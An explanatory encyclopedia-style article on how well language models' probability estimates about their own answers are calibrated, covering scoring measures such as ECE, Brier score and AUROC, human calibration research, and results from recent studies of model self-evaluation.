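# Calibration of language models' probability estimates about their own outputs

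## What does it mean for a language model's probability to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other probabilities she gives. The idea developed in meteorology and the psychology of judgment. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A well-calibrated probability would help someone who asks a model a medical or legal question judge how far to rely on the answer. But a language model yields several probabilities, and they can differ for the same answer.

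### Four probabilities from one question

Suppose a model is asked "What is the longest river in France?", to which the usual answer is the Loire. The figures here are invented. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, called the token probability, which one can read from its output layer. If the model gives 0.6 to "The" as the first token and then 0.8 to "Loire", a reply that opens with "The Loire" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Someone without access to the output layer can instead ask the question a hundred times and count the replies that name the Loire in any wording. If 93 do, the sampled frequency is 0.93. One can also ask the model how sure it is, and if it writes "95%", that is its stated confidence. Finally, one can show the model the question and the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the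 token "True", perhaps 0.85. Researchers call this P(True), though some recent studies use the name for a number the model writes in its reply.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.93 is mostly bookkeeping. The lower figure covers one way of opening the reply and the higher one covers every way of naming the river. With enough runs, the sampled frequency approaches the summed probability of all the texts that give that answer, provided the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. (Many services sharpen them first, which pushes the frequency of the favorite answer up.)

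In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) trace the other gaps to a failure to distinguish three tasks that people give language models: completing a text, choosing the best answer, and reporting the chance of an event. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 60% of the time. A model that completes the sentence "The coin landed on" should reproduce how often people write "heads" there, which may be more than 60% of the time. They cite work in which models favored heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

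If a model guesses an unseen toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and is scored only on whether it is right, it should answer "heads" every time. That wins 60% of the tosses, whereas answering "heads" on a random 60% of occasions wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The ideal token probability for "heads" is therefore 1, even though the outcome is far from certain. To get 0.6 from the model, one has to ask it to write down the probability of heads.

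Some results that look like faults fit this account. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that completes text should continue with "are" about as often as writers do. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should put nearly all of its probability on "are", because that is the correct reply. For the same reason, the token probability of an answer will tend to be higher than the chance that the answer is right. Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to call this a failure of calibration. They recommend having the model write out its probabilities, but they concede that the written figures are often poorly calibrated and that listing options with numbers becomes unworkable for long outputs.

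The argument is a good reason not to assume that token probabilities match the chances of events, but it does not rule out that they sometimes do. Wagner and Abend allow for the case in which the training texts are complete and faithful reports of what happened, and exam questions printed with their answer keys come fairly close to that. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, would predict best by assigning 0.7 to "B" if B is the key in about 70% of similar questions. Whether it does so has to be measured. P(True) does not fit neatly into any one of the tasks. Its two fixed replies remove the variety of wording, but by the coin argument, a model whose training rewards only correct verdicts should assign all its probability to "True" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

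### An exact text and the claim it makes

A sentence can have a low probability even when the model is certain to make the claim it expresses. Suppose a model produces a sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it. The probability of that exact sentence is 0.5^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the model was choosing between two synonyms at each of the twenty places, all 1,048,576 possible sentences are equally probable and make the same claim, so the probability that the model makes the claim is 1.

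Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained the model GPT-3 to put its confidence into words in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), draw the same line between uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim and uncertainty over the claim. A person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine and not about the string of letters "vaccine". In principle one can get from texts to claims by adding up:

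P(claim) = sum of P(text) over all texts that express the claim

For short answers, one can estimate the probability of a meaning by sampling many replies, grouping those that mean the same thing and counting them. Lin and colleagues point out that a complicated claim has too many possible paraphrases to list, and that the set of paraphrases has no clear boundary. It can also be unclear how to classify a reply. Wagner and Abend ask which outcome the text "probably heads" should count toward, and a long reply may contain a dozen claims of which only nine are right. Some researchers divide the logarithm of a text's probability by its length. For a 20-token sentence with a probability of one in a million, the result corresponds to about 0.5 per token. This makes long and short texts easier to compare, but the result is no longer the probability of any specific event.

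Even a perfect sum over paraphrases gives the probability that the model will make the claim, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true. After the words "According to a popular myth, the Great Wall of China is visible from", the next word is almost certainly "space", and even a model that can identify the myth as false should predict it. Wagner and Abend mention earlier research finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

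### Scoring a set of probabilities

A language model's probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. The model is overconfident if the share is lower than p and underconfident if it is higher.

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. If it gets 70% of questions right, it can simply assign a probability of 0.7 to every answer. Those probabilities lack discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,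 so a model that gives 0.2 to all its right answers and 0.1 to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Meteorologists also distinguish calibration from discrimination, as Wilson does in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Environment Canada.

Coherence is different again, because one can check it without knowing any outcomes. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, and two claims together can never be more probable than either alone (people often break the second rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy). Coherent probabilities can still be miscalibrated. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, an early version of what became the standard review of human calibration, add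 that correcting probabilities to improve their calibration can make them incoherent. Suppose someone gives three rival diagnoses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the past, the diagnoses she gave 0.8 were right 70% of the time, and those she gave 0.1 were right 10% of the time. If a colleague corrects each number to match her record, the three probabilities add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

The most common summary of calibration in research on language models is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the answers into groups (or bins) by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

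ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The psychologists Adams and Adams used a score of the same form in 1961. The score has well-known weaknesses. Taking the absolute value hides whether the forecaster was overconfident or underconfident. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the group boundaries, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. The model that assigns 0.7 to every answer also gets a perfect ECE of zero.

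The Brier score goes back to a short paper on rain. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about forecasters who were "playing the system", that is, who predicted whatever would score well in place of what they thought would happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, with p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong), the score is the average over all N answers:

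Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice as large. He illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on his scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The score removes the temptation that bothered Brier. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks the probability is q and announces p. The score she should expect is

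q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change the last term, and the one before it is smallest when p = q, so she does best by announcing what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute distance is not proper, because under it anyone who leans even slightly toward "yes" should announce 100%. Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train base models to predict text with this score, so one can hope for calibrated token probabilities about text, at least before post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

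A small example shows how the measures differ. A model answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it assigns 0.9 to every answer, its Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If it assigns 0.7 to every answer, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The second set of probabilities is better, but neither helps a user find the three wrong answers. The table adds two more sets of probabilities for the same ten answers, both of which assign a higher probability to five of the seven right answers than to the other five answers.

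| Confidence attached to the ten answers | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for all | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for five (all right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 for the first five, 0.5 for the other five | 0.205 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

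The three middle columns come from a way of splitting the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, and which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out in their 1976 review. One groups together all the answers that got the same probability. Let r be that probability, c the share of the group that was right, n the size of the group, and C the share right overall. Then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(r − c)² − (1/N) Σ n(c − C)² + C(1 − C)

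The first term of the Brier score, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. The second, resolution, grows as the groups differ more in accuracy, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, does not depend on the stated probabilities. For a model judging its own answers, it depends only on the fraction the model got right. A Brier score can therefore improve just because the questions became easier, since the uncertainty term is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The split into three terms is exact only if every answer in a group has the same probability, so it is an approximation with the broad bins that researchers often use.

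The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the four, yet its Brier score is better than that of the perfectly calibrated model that assigns 0.7 to every answer. Its probabilities are too close together, but they carry information about which answers are correct. Someone who knew its record could replace 0.6 with 1.0 and 0.5 with 0.4, which would produce the row above. No such relabeling can help a model that gives every answer the same probability. A study that reports only ECE therefore leaves out much of what a user would want to know.

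### How well people do

Psychologists studied calibration in people for decades before anyone studied it in language models. In a typical experiment, the subject reads a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, picks an answer, and says how likely it is to be right, from 50% to 100%. Overconfidence was the most common finding in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed in 1976. It was worse when people had to give ranges. When asked for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, subjects typically missed it on 20% to 50% of the questions.

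Overconfidence, however, is large on difficult questions and shrinks or turns into underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern now known as the hard-easy effect. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychology students and clinicians judged from personality tests whether a patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. In their first session, the students were right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, all groups together were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. Lichtenstein and colleagues report 16 experiments of their own in which accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder questions, but their confidence did not fall nearly enough to match their accuracy. To test whether the effect came from sorting questions into hard and easy after the results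 were in, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave separate hard and easy tests to new groups of subjects, and got much the same curves.

Knowing a subject well did not improve calibration either. Graduate students in psychology were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on equally difficult general-knowledge questions.

Weather forecasters were unusually well calibrated. In the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts of 1967 and 1968, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was only 0.03 for the period immediately ahead. Murphy attributed this to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to their making predictions on the job rather than in an experiment. The job would help because a forecaster states a probability, learns within a day whether it rained, and then does it again. Most people keep no such record. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman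 observed that people don't naturally group events by the probability they assigned them, so a person may never find out that only half of her 90% predictions came true. People also misremember their predictions. In one experiment, subjects recalled giving higher probabilities to events that had since happened than they had actually given.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect feedback to matter. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that an assessor who learns each outcome before judging the next event should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she can expect it only if she regards the events as independent. If the answers to a hundred questions all depend on one doubtful assumption, giving each answer a probability of 70% may be reasonable, even though all of them will be true or all will be false. A language model that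 answers these questions in separate conversations gets no feedback between them, so it is in the same position.

Still, feedback does not guarantee good calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an expert who predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year and learned the result each time, but showed signs of improvement only in the first few days. Even weather forecasters did badly in one experiment, which asked them to assign probabilities to ranges of temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead. Deliberate training has also had mixed results. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that subjects learned, and that what they learned carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for decision-makers, also describes bridge players and "superforecasters"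 (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) as well calibrated. Bridge players, at least, also find out quickly whether they were right.

### What a single event can show

If someone gives a claim a probability of 70% and it turns out to be false, that alone doesn't show she made a mistake, because three in ten such claims should be false. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, the later version of the review, contrast this with a judge who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent claims of which only 25 are true, and who has plainly gone wrong. Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, so it makes no sense to ask whether the 95% that a model gave to one answer about the Loire was calibrated. The exception is a probability of 100%, which a single false claim is enough to refute.

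One outcome carries a little evidence about which forecaster is better. If one model gave an event 0.9 and another gave it 0.6, and the event happens, the odds shift toward the first by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Such evidence adds up slowly. The model in the table that assigned 0.9 ten times and was right seven times could still be well calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. With 70 right out of 100, that chance falls below one in a million. Smaller errors take more data to detect. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated an assessor who says 0.2 when she should say 0.35 and 0.8 when she should say 0.7, and found that she could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 questions.

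The choice of the set matters as much as its size. In a 1960 experiment by F. R. Clarke, five listeners tried to recognize words through noise and rated how sure they were. They appeared well calibrated over all the words because their overconfidence about words that were hard to make out canceled their underconfidence about the clear ones. A language model could likewise be calibrated over a mixed set of questions but badly overconfident about drug doses, which are what a patient would care about.

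Testing calibration requires eventually finding out what was true. A rain gauge can confirm a forecast of rain the next day, and an atlas can confirm an answer about a French river. But when a model assigns 60% to one explanation of an event and 40% to its rival, the facts that would decide between them may never be found. In that case, one can test the two numbers for coherence but not for calibration.

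## How well do models judge whether their own answers are correct?

Most tests of how well a model judges its own work use trivia quizzes, exams and programming problems, because researchers can check the answers. The results vary widely. In 2026, two recent models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones quite reliably on trivia, while other leading models were badly overconfident on very hard exam questions.

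### Early tests of self-evaluation

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They first used multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt opened with a few solved examples. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The largest model chose that option too rarely, so although it could compare specific answers, it could not reliably tell whether any of them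 was right.

Kadavath and colleagues had models answer questions in their own words and then label each answer (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, math word problems and short programs. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples of judged answers helped, mainly by correcting how high or low the probabilities were and less by improving how well they ranked true answers above false ones.

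The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Showing a model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved P(True) considerably on short answers and less on programs and worked solutions. For instance, a model asked for the third US president might answer James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. Kadavath and colleagues put all five answers in the prompt and asked whether "James Monroe" was right. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them.

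Kadavath et al. (2022) trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would be right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The model therefore learned to predict how often it would be right, which is not quite the same as knowing the answer. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and still be right about three-quarters of the time.

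P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows results on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither training set included the math word problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
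| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination can carry over to a new task even when calibration does not, as happened with arithmetic. The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score was worse than on trivia. On story completion it gave consistently low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. On the math word problems, wider training made a mostly underconfident model overconfident.

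P(IK) reflects more than a question's general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different texts, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's.

### Recent models on trivia

Today's chatbots can write down the probability that their own answer is correct. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 100 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. Each model gave an answer and its confidence in the same reply. In a second request, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked it to write down the probability that the answer was true, which they also call P(True). They then asked each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the first. After they removed one question with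 a disputed answer, DeepSeek had answered 90 of the remaining 99 correctly and Sonnet 91.

| Model | Signal | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True), stated afterwards | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three samples | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
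| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True), stated afterwards | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three samples | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

The confidence that both models gave with their answers was informative. Assigning every DeepSeek answer a 91% chance of being correct, to match its overall accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.083, about twice that of the confidence DeepSeek gave with its answers. DeepSeek's P(True) scored worse than this constant guess because it averaged 77.6%, while 90.9% of the answers were correct. DeepSeek was underconfident when it judged its answers afterward, but it still ranked them well.

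These figures are based on very few mistakes, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. If DeepSeek had got one more question wrong and given that answer its highest confidence, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.86. The study therefore can't show which model is better at judging its own answers, or whether Sonnet's P(True) is really better than the confidence it states with the answer.

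The wording of the request also affected the scores. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for P(True) in two other ways. One asked for the chance that the answer was wrong, which they then subtracted from one. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, which would change whether a program using that cutoff passed them on. No wording was best in every case. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

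A smaller test used longer texts. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. With only five false claims, this result is little more than an illustration, but a reader who trusted every claim rated above 0.8 could easily have accepted false statements.

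### Agreement between samples

In the trivia test, agreement among repeated answers was the weakest of the three signals of correctness for both models. DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in all three extra samples for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. Three samples also give a coarse measure, since the score can take only four values. More samples would give finer scores when the model's answers vary, but they can't distinguish a true belief from a false one that the model always repeats. Averaging agreement with stated confidence raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926, but both changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

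Agreement did better in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares it with stated confidence and a signal from inside the model. The ECEs were nearly the same, between 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so it separated groups of answers with different accuracy much more sharply. The overall figures cover different questions for each signal, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result makes it unlikely that agreement is always the weaker signal.

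Some figures for repeated sampling are higher than a user could achieve because they rely on the answer key. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, but the confidence score it uses is the number of those samples that were correct. The result shows that the model nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong. A user without the answer key could only count how often the samples agree with each other.

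### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and the testers compute a root-mean-square calibration error (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). This measure resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, because it squares the gaps before averaging them. When the test was first published, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 percentage points.

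The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results as of February 18, 2026, five of which appear below. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy, which is the calibration error a model would get by claiming 100% confidence on every answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
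| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

Gemini answered the most questions correctly, but its calibration error was close to that of a model that always reports 100% confidence. Claude and GPT-5 Pro were also far too confident, though less so by this rough comparison. Accuracy has risen since. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Higher accuracy by itself tends to lower calibration error, so the February numbers probably do not describe these models.

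The way the organizers chose the questions makes models look more overconfident than they would on an ordinary exam. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it or, with multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 90%, and 100 of them are wrong. A test of only those 100 questions would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. Newer models don't make all the mistakes of the models used to screen the questions, but they probably share some of them. The exam is good evidence that models don't lower their confidence enough on questions of this kind, but weaker evidence of how overconfident they are on the questions people usually ask.

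### Predicting success at a task

A model that writes software or does other tasks on a computer has to judge whether it can do a given task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models do this in three experiments. All three included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the first two also included models from Meta. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

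In the first experiment, the models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before they tried. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

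In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a hypothetical dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. The tasks were chosen so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The model could see the results of its earlier jobs. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little but accepted far fewer offers, eventually only about half, and its profit rose. It had mainly become more cautious, not better at picking out the right jobs. All the models continued to predict a success rate above 50%, even after repeated failures.

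This experiment also gives evidence that models act on the probabilities they state. Barkan and colleagues found that these probabilities strongly predicted which jobs a model accepted. The models' choices were roughly rational given those probabilities, but they were bad choices because the probabilities were too high.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. They could take up to 70 actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and after each action they estimated their chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, which eroded their early improvement in telling the two apart. Most of the OpenAI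 models got better at telling success from failure as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at any of this than those that did not.

### Comparing one model with another

Ranking models by calibration error can mislead, because a model's accuracy affects its rank. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 90%, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.41, although they express confidence in the same way. The first model's confidence is closer to its accuracy, which matters to its users, but neither model has shown any ability to recognize its mistakes.

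Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that this effect is strong in practice. They compared small models with large ones from the same family, and models with extended reasoning switched on and off. The larger the difference in accuracy between two models, the larger the difference in ECE tended to be, with a correlation of −0.67. They then repeated the comparisons in three ways that control for accuracy:

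- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- They gave the stronger model's wrong answers more weight, until its weighted accuracy matched that of the weaker model.
- They had both models judge the same pool of answers, made up of one from each.

The model with the better expected calibration error (ECE) often ranked behind the other model under the three methods. Depending on the method and how the models were asked for their confidence, the ranking reversed in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models and up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without extended reasoning. The model that won in the original ranking also won under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons.

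These reversals do not show that the original rankings were wrong. For example, a model that gives every answer 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. To match it to a rival with 50% accuracy, the second method weights each right answer by 0.56 and each wrong one by 5. Half of the weighted answers are then wrong, so the model appears overconfident by 40 points. The first method distorts the result in the same direction, because it discards more right answers from the stronger model than from the weaker one. The shared pool avoids this problem, but it also tests how models judge answers they would not have given themselves. Yang and colleagues recommend reading the three results together. The ordinary calibration error is still the relevant number for deciding whether a user can take a model's 90% at face value.

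Mistakes in answer keys cause a different problem, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. In the trivia study, automatic scoring at first counted 14 errors for DeepSeek and 12 for Sonnet. Meyer and colleagues read through them and found that four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's were in fact correct. One answer was "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". In another case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who had won eight. Together with a disputed question they removed, these cases made up about a third of the apparent errors. However, they checked only answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a faulty key.

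The problem may be larger on difficult exams, where few people can check the answers. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organizers partly confirmed this and planned regular revisions. If 30% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with complete confidence will seem overconfident by 30 points. Errors in the key could therefore account for much of a calibration error of 50 points in those subjects, but not of an error of 80.

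### Small models that are always sure

The confidence that small models state is often useless. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports results for several small models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the token probabilities of the same answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct often failed to give a readable number. With one wording of the prompt, it gave one for only 0.2% of the items in a test of whether sentences were positive or negative.

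A model's stated confidence can give a user little information about whether its answer is correct. In Cacioli's test on 1,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B stated its maximum confidence for almost 98% of its answers and was right on 57%. The AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats this pattern as a failure of measurement, not as ordinary overconfidence. Relabeling these confidence values cannot make them useful, but a more elaborate prompt might still get useful ones from the same model.

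Small models do better when researchers read their token probabilities. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) computed P(True) from the output layer for models ranging from Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1. On a medical entrance exam, GPT-4.1 answered 42% of the questions correctly and Ministral 20%, but their AUROCs were about the same, at 0.64 and 0.65. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's AUROC was clearly higher, at 0.71 compared with Ministral's 0.57. None of these values is high, so the study shows that small models can be about as good as a large one at a task neither does well. Adding a "none of the above" option and using its probability as a warning sign usually improved the AUROC. This fits with the trouble Kadavath and colleagues had with the same option, since a model can use it too rarely overall and still give it more probability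 when its other answers are bad.

P(True) does not always beat simpler signals. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared it with the average token probability of the chosen answer. On a set of difficult science questions, P(True) raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA the AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and for TinyLlama-1.1B it fell from 0.562 to 0.363. A value below 0.5 means that the model tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones, which is a particular risk with questions built around popular misconceptions.

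### Signals inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may also contain information about its accuracy that does not appear in its written answer. Researchers look for this information by fitting a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the activations. For Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli found that a probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence on the same questions.

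Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how internal signals of accuracy and stated confidence are related in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly, and fitted a probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual share. The share is close to what P(IK), a model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, was meant to capture. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state when asked only for its confidence.

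Each probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Miao and Ungar found a cosine below 0.04 between the accuracy and confidence directions at every layer of the network, so the model's likely accuracy and its stated confidence seemed almost unrelated. They could move Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on trivia from 48% down to 18% or up to 88% by pushing the activations along the confidence direction.

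Miao and Ungar also compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. When the model stated only its confidence, the two differences were mildly aligned in the later layers, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the differences pointed in opposing directions, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed for an honest estimate but fail to use it when they write the number.

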